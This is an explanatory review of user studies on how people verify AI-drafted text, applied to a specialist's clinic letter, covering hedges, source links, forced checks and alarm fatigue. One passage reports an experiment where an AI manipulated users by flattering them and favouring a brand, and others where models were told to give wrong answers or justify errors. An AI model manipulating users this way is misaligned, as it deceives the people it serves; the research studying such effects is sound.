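Software can also express doubt in words. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people and eight yes-or-no medical questions similar to those in the heatmap experiment. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and again half were wrong. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

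| Wording | Agreed with the AI | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. General hedges shifted both in the same direction, but not significantly. Even first-person hedges only brought accuracy back to about the 74.2% that people reached without any AI.

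The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so the hedges didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. Accuracy improved because people became more cautious about wrong answers while still accepting most of the right ones. When the hedges were in the first person, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A plain sentence thus prompted people to check answers, which the heatmap had failed to do. The two experiments can't be compared directly, though, because they used different AI answers and recruited people from different platforms. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again.

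Hedges can cause confusion in a document that someone else will read. If the draft letter reads "it seems that the patient takes 5 mg of apixaban", the family doctor may think that the specialist is unsure. Clinical text already uses words such as "likely" to express medical uncertainty, and clinicians edit them with care, so a reader couldn't tell whether a hedge came from the software or the specialist. A first-person note in the margin, such as "I'm not sure this dose matches the record", would make the source clear and disappear when the specialist signs the letter. Kim and colleagues tested hedges only inside the answer, so a team would have to test such notes for itself.

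### When shades add information

Shading helps when a reviewer can't check every claim and the darker claims are more likely to be wrong. Suppose five claims in the specialist's letter have calibrated error probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%, which makes one error on average. A doctor with time for two checks would find 0.8 errors on average by checking the two darkest claims. If all five were marked identically and the doctor had no other clue, two checks would find 0.4 errors on average. A doctor who checks all five claims finds the same errors with or without shading, but with shading also has to interpret the shades.

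Graded shades can also help when the doctor has information the software lacks. A faintly tinted apixaban dose may not be worth checking for most patients, but it is for one whose dose the specialist changed that morning. Where the extra risk is predictable, as with doses in general, the designer can account for it in the cut-off for marking that kind of claim, and a single mark is enough.

The number of shades should depend on how many the team can test. With ten shades, a test set containing 50 wrong claims has an average of only five per shade, which is too few to show whether each shade is riskier than the one below it. Even 50 wrong claims are hard to collect when errors are rare. Two or three shades are easier to verify and to tell apart on a screen.

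A detector that compares the letter with the record can label the apixaban dose as contradicted and the statement about bleeding as unsupported. Varying the shade of red would add little to those labels, because the doctor has to look for the evidence in both cases.

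## Linking claims to their sources

A source link is meant to help reviewers find evidence faster. If the apixaban dose in the specialist's letter linked to the medication list, the doctor would find 2.5 mg there instead of the letter's 5 mg and could correct the letter in seconds. This works only if the link leads to the right passage and the doctor opens it. But people don't open most links, and an unopened link can still make a claim look well supported.

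### Three ways to make a link

A drafting model can add citations as it writes. The software numbers the passages in the patient's record and includes them in the prompt, and the model puts the number of the supporting passage after each claim. The interface turns the numbers into links. This takes little extra computation, but the model generates a citation number the same way it generates any other token, so it can cite the wrong passage for a correct claim.

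Other software searches the record after the draft is finished, looking for the passage that best matches each claim. This works with any drafting model, but a passage that contradicts a claim can match it very closely. The apixaban entry in the medication list differs from the claim in the specialist's letter only in the number, so the software would probably link the two. A doctor who took the link as confirmation, instead of opening it, would miss the error.

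In the third method, software fills in the values. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes models that write the name of a data field, such as "apixaban.dose", wherever a value belongs. The software then replaces the name with the field's contents, and readers can hover over the value to see where it came from. With this method, the letter would have had the right dose as long as the model chose the right field.

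In a test on summaries of basketball games, more than 99% of the models' references pointed to the right statistic. When software instead added links by searching the finished text for values from the data, only 35% to 46% were right. Many statistics in a game have the same value, just as a patient's record may list 5 mg for several drugs.

Copying needs data in named fields, so it suits a medication list better than free-text notes. In up to 4% of the game summaries and biographies, at least one field name was invalid and the text showed "undefined" instead of the value. The words around a correct value can also be wrong, such as when the letter gives the right dose of a drug that the patient has stopped taking.

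Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also had 60 people check game summaries for errors, with and without the hover feature. The researchers made each error by swapping one reference for another with a similar value, so each wrong number matched the field it referenced, but that field was the wrong one. People found errors equally often either way but took 20% less time with the feature. Links like these may save time without catching more wrong doses, at least when reviewers already check carefully.

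### How links fail

A dead link is the easiest failure to detect, because software can test every link before the reviewer sees the draft. While preparing chatbot answers for an experiment, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (*The Decision to Verify*, 2026) found that the model sometimes gave dead links. They generated new answers until all the links worked.

Some references are invented. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a rate of 0.6% for ChatGPT's academic references on topics with broad scientific consensus, but warns that rates vary greatly by topic. *GhostCite* (2026) studies how invented references get into published papers.

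A real source may also fail to support the claim it is cited for. LLRX's *How to Spot AI Hallucinations Like a Reference Librarian* describes an AI that cited a study for the opposite of its conclusion. The study had warned about algorithms amplifying bias, and anyone who opened it could have noticed the error.

Passages quoted out of context are harder to catch. Suppose the patient took 5 mg of apixaban last year, before a kidney specialist lowered the dose. If the letter still gave 5 mg and linked to last year's note, a doctor who checked the link would find a genuine passage containing the same dose and become more confident in the error. Showing the date and author next to the passage would help, as would always linking current doses to the current medication list.

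Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *VArify* that an answer can be wrong because it doesn't follow the evidence, because the search retrieved the wrong evidence, or because the source itself is wrong or incomplete. In one of their examples, a user asked why spinach is good for gout, and the system looked up gout but didn't recognise spinach as a food to search for. The only sign of this was a missing row in a table. They also found that users can't verify information that is in neither the search results nor their own knowledge.

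Few broad studies have measured how often citations support their claims, and the best known, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* by Liu, Zhang and Liang, dates from 2023. Across the four AI search engines it evaluated, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These rates are a poor guide to current models, but a hospital should measure both in its own drafts. The first shows how many claims lack adequate evidence, and the second shows how often a doctor who opens a link will find support for the claim.

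### How often people open links

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked people's browsing in March 2025 and found that only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary, led to a click on a source cited in it. Many of those searches probably had low stakes, while a doctor signing a letter has much more reason to check the sources.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of AI chatbots, people did not check references often. With ChatGPT, they hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked about 12%, the highest rates for any system in the study. Satisfaction remained high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

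Yazan and colleagues showed that people may check an answer without using its links. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. A browser extension recorded the pages people opened. Excluding AI tools and AI summaries, only 1% of those pages came from links in the chatbot's answers. Most people preferred to run their own search, and the researchers had provided a button for this.

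Of the participants, 82 opened at least one page that wasn't AI-generated for each of the six questions, while 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open such pages, but whether the chatbot's answer was right made no clear difference. A hospital therefore can't assume that doctors will open the links on wrong claims unless something else in the display draws attention to them.

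Opening more of these pages didn't make people more accurate either. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict or mislead, so finding a relevant page wasn't enough to answer correctly. Checking a dose against a current medication list should be easier.

### Opened links and unopened links

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that measured whether people opened links and how links affected them. 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions, choosing between two possible answers after seeing an AI's answer. The AI's answers were wrong half the time. Each came alone, with three source links, with a paragraph of explanation, or with both. The researchers asked participants not to search the web themselves.

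| What came with the AI's answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Confidence when the AI was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Sources and explanation | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

Sources on their own improved accuracy whether the AI was right or wrong. They also made people more confident when the AI was wrong, even though more than two-thirds of their answers in those cases were still incorrect. Some participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible.

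Participants opened a link in only about 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. The next table combines the answers with and without explanations.

| Links | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None provided | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Provided but not opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

When the AI was wrong, most of the advantage appeared among people who opened a link. They may already have been more careful, so the table probably overstates the effect of opening one. They also took about twice as long per question, and they still answered incorrectly 63% of the time when the AI was wrong.

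The links in the experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. If the sources were poor, people might still feel reassured by the links but gain nothing from checking them.

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, and sources lost most of their benefit when an explanation accompanied them. People also seemed to open slightly fewer links when they had an explanation, though the difference could be due to chance. Explanations may have had the same effect in Kamei and colleagues' highlighting experiment. People also clicked fewer links when Villavicencio and colleagues showed uncertainty for each reasoning step.

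Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answer was that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. Review software could look for such contradictions within a draft, such as two different doses of apixaban in the same letter, and link the two passages.

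### Evidence that needs no click

A designer can avoid the problem of unopened links by showing the evidence beside the text. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 560 people, who each rated the accuracy of nine AI answers from 1 to 5. One group saw the answers alone, and a second saw them next to a screenshot of the top three Google results. A third group had to run a search, with the query already typed in, and upload a screenshot of the results.

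A third of the answers were correct, a third had subtle errors and a third had obvious ones. One subtly wrong answer was that swallowed chewing gum can often block the intestines. In the obviously wrong version, the gum wraps itself around the internal organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

| Search results | Correct answers | Subtle errors | Obvious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
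| Fixed | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Fixed search results and people's own searches both made people more sceptical of false answers, to about the same degree. In both groups, about 91% of the sets of results contained a correct answer. This suggests that the evidence mattered more than who had searched for it. Only people who searched for themselves gave higher ratings to correct answers.

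Subtle errors still got average ratings of about 3.4, closer to "completely accurate" than to "completely inaccurate". A wrong but plausible dose is a subtle error. The researchers measured ratings rather than decisions, so the results don't show how many people would have corrected the answers.

People who saw search results rated the AI system lower overall (3.3 versus 3.55), probably because they noticed more of its mistakes. As in the highlighting experiments, users' opinions did not reliably reflect what helped them.

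Reinhard, Li and colleagues' *Fact or Fiction?* (2025) reports an online experiment with 97 people. Both factual and analogical explanations helped people detect fabrications in AI answers, but took more time and mental effort than no explanation. In *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work*, also by Reinhard, Li and colleagues, factual explanations include references and the relevant paragraphs, while analogical ones show similar past cases. If the experiment used the terms the same way, its explanations gave people material to compare with the answer. The explanations in the 308-person experiment mainly gave reasons to think the answer was right.

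### Passage or document

The form of the evidence also matters once a reviewer opens it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge details that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it had found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the whole article, and a second could open the three paragraphs that best matched the detail. A third could open a language model's explanation, which the researchers described to participants as a check by a different AI.

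The last two columns of the table are estimates based on the overall accuracy and on how often people accepted the details (71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5%).

| Evidence | Time per judgement | Correct judgements | Wrong details caught | Correct details accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 74% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 40% | 98% |

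The three groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but people with the AI explanation missed about three in five of the wrong details. If only 5% of the details had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the group with the explanation would have had the highest overall accuracy, about 95%, while still missing about three in five of the errors. A hospital that compared displays by overall accuracy could easily choose the most dangerous one.

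The explanation was close to a worst case, because Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify each detail, right or wrong, though its output sometimes included objections anyway. An explanation that gave arguments for and against the detail might do less harm. The experiment also measured only what happened after people opened the evidence, because the researchers excluded responses from people who hadn't.

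Paragraphs seem a good default for a simple fact such as a dose. People judged each one about 13 seconds faster than with the whole article, and caught at least as many errors. But they also rejected about one in six correct details, possibly because the paragraphs didn't always contain enough information. For lists and summaries, which may depend on several parts of an article, people were clearly more accurate with the whole article than with the AI explanation. They also tended to be more accurate with the whole article than with paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance.

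The letter could therefore show the relevant line of the medication list, with a link to the full list and the date of the last change. A claim such as "kidney function has been stable" depends on several test results, so a link to only one of them would be misleading. A link to the top of a long document is little better, because the doctor still has to search it. Kahl and colleagues cite research showing that clinical notes grew 60% longer over a decade.

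The passage can appear in a side panel or when the doctor hovers over the claim. Hovering was more common than clicking in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier research in which building the evidence into the page, for example with drop-down buttons, made people engage with it more. Lee and colleagues show the evidence before the answer, so that the answer doesn't influence how people read the evidence. They observed only six food researchers using this design and didn't compare its accuracy with that of an ordinary display.

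### Clinical and legal tools

Some AI scribes link the draft note to the conversation. In Abridge's product, for example, a doctor can select part of the note to find the matching part of the transcript and recording, and so would not have to check the note from memory alone. The recording matters because the transcript can be wrong too. If the speech recogniser transcribed "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams", both the note and the linked transcript would contain the wrong dose, but the doctor could catch the error by listening to the recording.

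Summaries of existing records can link to the original notes instead. In the San Diego evaluation, a link to the cardiologist's note would have shown that the narrowing of the patient's heart valve was "severe", not "moderate". Kahl and colleagues suggest that doctors may need access to the source data to verify summaries, but they didn't test whether links would help or how often doctors would open them. A hospital that introduces links can log how often doctors open them and for which kinds of claim.

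Links can also run from the record to the draft, which would help reviewers find omissions. The software could use the same checklist as an omissions panel and mark the items in the clinic note that no claim in the letter refers to, such as the repeat blood test.

Legal research tools typically search a database of laws and court decisions and link their answers to what they find. This should prevent most invented cases like those in *Mata v. Avianca*, but the linked decision may still not support the answer. *Hallucination-Free?*, by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and found that the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The paper's definition of hallucination included answers that cited a real source for something it didn't support. These rates may be out of date, as the companies have had time to improve the tools.

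A higher court may have overruled even a decision that supports the answer. Legal databases have long offered citators, which list how later courts have treated a decision. A link that also showed this history would help reviewers spot an outdated source, as a date beside a drug dose would.

### Claims with no source

The letter's unsupported statement that the patient has no history of bleeding shouldn't have a link. But in a letter with 39 other links, a doctor could easily overlook the missing one. A label such as "no source found" would make the gap clear.

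People sometimes treat missing sources as a warning. In the 308-person experiment, 29 participants wrote that they had gone against the AI's answer when it came without sources, and one called the lack of links a "red flag". But the warning works only if the software leaves a claim unlinked when no source supports it. If it always links the closest match, it might link the statement about bleeding to a normal blood count, which is related to bleeding but doesn't show that the patient has never had any.

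A detector that compares each claim with the record can filter the links and add a label such as "differs from record" to the apixaban link. Supported claims need only an ordinary link, because a label such as "verified" could discourage the doctor from opening the link.

A doctor won't open 40 links in every letter, so the riskiest claims should come first here too. Participants in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), a study of how peer reviewers check references, suggested dividing the work between people and AI based on how important each citation is. In the clinic letter, the software could automatically show the evidence for every drug dose and link to the rest.

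## Making the reviewer stop and check

Reviewers leave most source links unopened, so a designer may add a forced check, a step they must complete before signing. Medicine already uses forced checks such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, as Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) explain in *To Trust or to Think*. The researchers in the MIT and Accenture experiment called their highlights friction, but highlights are not forced checks because readers can ignore them.

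### What each check compels

Forced checks come in at least six forms. The table applies them to the specialist's letter.

| What the doctor must do | What it compels | How to get past it without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the apixaban dose before seeing the draft's | Forming an answer | Type a guess, then accept the draft's dose |
| Wait 30 seconds before signing | Spending time | Look at something else |
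| Open the medication list | Putting the evidence on screen | Open it and close it again |
| Confirm or change each flagged claim | A separate decision on each flag | Click "confirm" every time |
| Answer a question about the text | Finding a fact or a reason | Copy from the draft or pick at random |
| Complete a partial explanation | Reconstructing some of the reasoning | Write whatever leads to the AI's answer |

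A check is harder to cheat when the software can distinguish careless responses from careful ones. Suppose the doctor has to type in the apixaban dose. If the letter is on the screen, the doctor can copy "5 mg" from it without opening the record. If the software hides the letter's dose until the doctor has typed one, the doctor has to get it from the record or from memory. If the doctor then types 2.5 mg and the letter has 5 mg, the software can stop the letter even if it can't determine which dose is right. A doctor who types the usual 5 mg out of habit would still pass the check.

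Neither a 30-second wait nor opening a document allows such a comparison. Asking reviewers to confirm flags has a further weakness, because choosing "confirm" takes one click, while choosing "change" means more work.

What the reviewer sees during the check also matters. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises existing forcing designs for explaining only the machine's own decision. A doctor who had to read the model's reasons for writing 5 mg would be reading an argument for the error, but the medication list would show the correct dose of 2.5 mg.

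### The meal experiment

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. For each choice, people picked from a list of about ten ingredients. A simulated AI made correct suggestions for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

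Some people worked without AI. Others used one of two ordinary displays, which showed the suggestion and an explanation straight away. One of these also stated the AI's confidence when it was low. There were three forced designs:

- **On demand:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Own answer first:** people chose without help, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
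- **Wait:** a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.

The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forced designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced designs clearly reduced over-reliance, from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI did far better on the same meals, so the forced designs recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. The three forced designs didn't differ clearly from each other, so the experiment can't show whether making people wait works as well as making them answer in advance.

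Accuracy over all meals hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with ordinary displays and 67% with forced designs. If those estimates are right, forced designs would lower overall accuracy if the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. Errors in clinic letters are much rarer than that. A doctor with the record open is less likely to reject a correct dose than someone guessing at carbohydrates is to reject a correct answer, but a hospital should measure wrong corrections as well as missed errors.

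### Who likes forced checks and who benefits

When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, though the differences in average ratings were small. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.78 for ordinary displays and 3.62 for forced designs, a gap that could be due to chance. But they rated the forced designs as clearly more complex, at 2.95 compared with 2.64.

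Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They split the participants at the median and compared how often each half chose the best option for both ingredients despite a wrong suggestion. In the half that enjoyed thinking more, the rate rose from 2% with ordinary displays to 11% with forced designs. In the other half it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

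The researchers conclude that forced checks mainly help people who like to think hard. The evidence for that is mixed, because both halves of the participants clearly improved at finding the ingredient to replace, from 8% to 29% in the first half and from 9% to 26% in the second. The researchers also tested each half separately, and a clear gain in only one half wouldn't show that the gains differ.

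The people who enjoyed thinking liked the designs that forced them to think less than the ordinary ones, while the others showed no clear preference. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest stricter checks for people less inclined to think hard, who may need them more and seem not to mind them. Most hospitals would probably find it easier to vary the check by the risk of the claim than by the doctor's personality.

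### Questions about an AI's plan

Longer texts make it harder to decide what to ask. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI output for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Each task came with the AI's plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a missing step, a wrong step or some irrelevant steps.

After a first look, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. A second group had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the output, and the researchers checked whether the feedback showed that the person had noticed the error.

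Over-reliance was lowest in the group asked about assumptions and highest in the group asked what would happen if a step failed. The difference between these two groups was statistically clear, but neither differed clearly from the group asked no question. The main comparison therefore suggests that asking about assumptions is better than asking about a failed step, but not that either is better than asking nothing.

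Even that is uncertain, because the ranking is reversed in a second analysis, which adjusts for the task and for differences between people. There, people were accurate 33% of the time with the question about assumptions, 52% with no question and 58% with the question about a failed step. They were also more accurate on the plans with errors, although the unadjusted results show the opposite. Counting inaccurate feedback as accurate would explain both reversals, but the paper describes the two sets of results as consistent. Until someone resolves the conflict, the experiment is a poor basis for choosing a question.

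People's behavior during the check is more informative. They could have clicked through, because the software accepted any answer, but on average they answered the question about assumptions for more than one step of the plan. In separate interviews with 12 people, both questions often prompted them to return to source material they had skipped. A doctor reviewing clinic letters also needs to return to the source material, although a question about the medication list would prompt this more directly.

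Partial explanations leave out some of the AI's reasoning so that the reader has to supply it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that when De Jong and colleagues tested them in 2025, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but were less effective than complete ones. The paper also cites a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people were better at judging statements when the AI put its assessment as a question than when it gave an explanation.

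A question such as "Does the medication list give the same dose?" would be easy to add for the apixaban line. Deliberately leaving out evidence would only make the right dose harder to find.

### Checking when it is cheap

Buçinca and colleagues explain over-reliance as a mental habit in which people seldom think through each suggestion and instead follow a general impression of how good the AI is. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose between accepting the AI's answer with no effort, doing the task themselves and checking the answer, even if the choice isn't fully conscious. If checking takes about as much effort as doing the task, many will accept the answer.

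They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI:

- **Harder mazes:** on easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance. As the mazes got harder, people who saw an explanation over-relied less than people who saw only the AI's answer.
- **Clearer explanations:** the easier an explanation was to follow, the more it reduced over-reliance.
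- **Higher pay:** people over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money.
- **The value of an explanation:** people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to follow, and on explanations for harder mazes.

A simple version of the theory is that people check a claim if

p · B > c,

where p is the chance they give to its being wrong, B is what they would gain by catching the error, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose catching an average error in a letter is worth an hour of the doctor's time, and the doctor correctly believes that 0.5% of claims are wrong. Checking a claim is then worth up to 18 seconds. The doctor would open a link that leads straight to the right line in 10 seconds, but wouldn't search the record for two minutes.

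A flag makes checking more worthwhile because it raises p. At the loose cut-off in the section on marked spans, 3.9% of flagged claims are wrong when the overall error rate is 0.5%. This justifies spending up to 140 seconds checking a flagged claim, just enough for the two-minute search. A doctor who trusts the software too much will underestimate p and may not even open the quick link.

In the theory, a forced check changes how much time and effort each of the reviewer's options takes. If the doctor has to wait 30 seconds before signing anyway, a 10-second check during the wait adds almost no time. A locked button prevents the doctor from skipping the check, but faking it can still take less effort than doing it properly. The designer then has to make the honest check the easiest way to unlock the button, for example by placing the medication list beside the empty box for the dose.

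Reviewers may not need to be forced to check if the evidence is easy to see. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, showing people search results worked about as well against false answers as making them search. But the maze experiments make this approach look better than it is, because a maze has one correct exit and a good explanation can make it obvious. No display can make a claim such as "kidney function has been stable" as easy to check.

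### When forcing did not help

Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forced checks with 373 people who made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of the three reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations, and they failed most clearly among people with a low need for cognition. That fits the pattern in the meal experiment. The kind of judgement may also matter, because someone estimating a risk of violence has no medication list to compare the answer with. Thinking more may only bring in more of the person's own assumptions, which can be biased in the same direction.

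A trial by Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), *Can You Tell Me?*, tested a gentler approach. Each of the 261 participants used a search engine to answer one medical question, such as whether traction helps low back pain. One group saw ordinary search results. A second group also saw a summary from an AI that the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer. A third group saw the results, the wrong summary and a chat aid. The aid asked people how they would judge a source and suggested ways to check claims, but didn't answer the medical question.

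| | Search results | Results and wrong summary | Results, wrong summary and chat aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |

The group with the chat aid was nine percentage points more accurate than the group with only the wrong summary, but with groups of this size that difference could easily be chance. Bink and colleagues suggest that the aid may have reduced the harm from the summary, because the group with the aid didn't differ clearly from the group with ordinary results. But the group with the aid was still almost 14 points less accurate, so the trial doesn't show that the aid made up for the wrong summary.

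The second row suggests why the aid didn't help more. Nearly everyone who had it used it, for about three minutes on average, and most did so before searching. Fewer than half then opened a search result. Across all groups, people who opened a result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't. The aid seems to have taken up time that people could have spent looking at evidence. One participant complained that it "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results", while another said it "made me think rather than just searching without thinking".

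The chat aid was optional, so the trial didn't test a step that reviewers must complete before continuing. Its results are still a reason to avoid checks that make people reflect without showing them the source. A doctor who spends a minute answering general questions about the letter's reliability has a minute less to check the medication list.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether warnings work better when people must respond to them. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI that tried to steer them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without warnings and 53.7% with warnings at the moment of manipulation, a clear reduction. When they also had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either figure. With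 about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a benefit or harm from the written responses, but it gave no sign that they were worth the effort.

Forced checks can also make automation bias worse, according to work cited in *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models in decisions. Reviewers' response to repeated prompts may be part of the reason (see the section on alarm fatigue).

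### Choosing which claims to check

None of these experiments forced people to check marked claims in a long document. They used meals, mazes, risk judgements, medical questions and conversations. Ghosh and colleagues' drafts were the closest, at up to about 650 words, but the questions were about the plan, not particular sentences. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite related evidence from computer security, a 2013 study by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which interface elements that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. But a security warning usually concerns one action, while a letter may contain 40 claims.

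Checking all 40 would take 20 minutes at 30 seconds each, longer than many doctors would need to write the letter. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving the most effective checks for the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially. The table applies this to the letter, assuming 0.5% of claims are wrong and using the loose and strict cut-offs from the section on marked spans.

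| Claims with a forced check | Checks per letter | Time per letter | Wrong claims covered | Time per wrong claim reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 20 minutes | 100% | 100 minutes |
| Above the loose cut-off | 4.1 | 2 minutes | 80% | 13 minutes |
| Above the strict cut-off | 0.9 | 30 seconds | 60% | 4 minutes |

If catching an error is worth an hour and the doctor would find 60% of errors anyway, a 30-second check is worthwhile for claims with at least a 2.1% chance of being wrong. Claims above the loose cut-off have an average chance of 3.9%, so they are worth checking on average. But this assumes that the check always works. If it catches only half of the errors the doctor would otherwise miss, the minimum rises to 4.2%, and only claims above the strict cut-off are worth checking on average.

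Selective checks need a better score than highlighting does, because a doctor can ignore a false flag but loses 30 seconds to every unnecessary check. The score has to separate a 2% risk of error from a 4% risk, which takes many labelled letters when errors are rare. It also has to be high for errors the model makes confidently, which is a reason to base it on a comparison with the record instead of on token probability.

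A simpler rule selects claims by type. Checking every drug dose, for example, requires no score, so it works even when the model is confident. The checks take just as long when a letter has no errors, but a hospital can predict that time and limit the rule to the most dangerous drugs.

Selective checks can affect more than the claims they apply to. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 100 people, who answered 60 multiple-choice questions on four subjects and could ask a language model for help. A short quiz first estimated how well each person knew each subject. In one group, people who had outscored the model in a subject had to click a second button before seeing its answer. A message beside the button reminded them how their score compared with the model's.

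The extra click made people consult the model less, without a clear change in their accuracy. They consulted it less even in biology, where nobody had done well enough to get the extra click. Collins and colleagues suggest that the reminders lowered people's opinion of the model in general or raised their confidence in themselves. In a clinic letter, having to check every dose might make the doctor more suspicious of the other claims, or it might make the doctor assume that anything without a required check has already been verified. The experiment doesn't show which would happen, because it measured how often people asked for help, not how carefully they read.

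### Forced checks for the specialist's letter

The three errors in the letter call for different checks. For apixaban, the software can hide the dose, show the current medication list and ask the doctor to enter the dose. There is no passage to open for the statement that the patient has no history of bleeding, so the software can ask the doctor whether it came from the record, the patient or neither. If the doctor chooses "neither", the software removes the statement from the letter. A doctor in a hurry could choose "the patient" without having asked, but that would put a false answer on file.

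To catch the missing blood test, the software can ask what follow-up the doctor has planned before it shows the draft. If the doctor enters "repeat kidney function in two weeks", the software can flag that the letter leaves it out. This could work even if the doctor never recorded the plan, whereas an omissions panel based on the record would miss the test. The check adds only one short question per letter, but it depends on the doctor remembering the test.

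## Alarm fatigue and errors in unmarked text

Most people in the experiments on flags were probably using the display for the first time. A doctor who reviews letters every day will form habits, and may start dismissing flags without checking them or stop reading the unflagged text. These habits could cancel out the benefit of flagging. Hospitals have long seen staff ignore alerts from prescribing software, and the best evidence on unmarked errors comes from breast screening.

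### How often doctors override alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software may warn that it interacts with another drug the patient takes. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an override rate of 79.8%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier analysis of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated the rate at 90%.

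Many overrides are reasonable, because many alerts are irrelevant to the patient. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs with often-overridden alerts and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The loose cut-off would have about the same precision on letters in which 1% of claims are wrong. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at another hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe, and that pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed.

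People who get used to dismissing alerts may also dismiss the ones that matter. In a survey reported in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. Estimates of how many overrides are inappropriate vary too widely to be useful, from 3.2% to over 90% in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review.

### What predicts overrides

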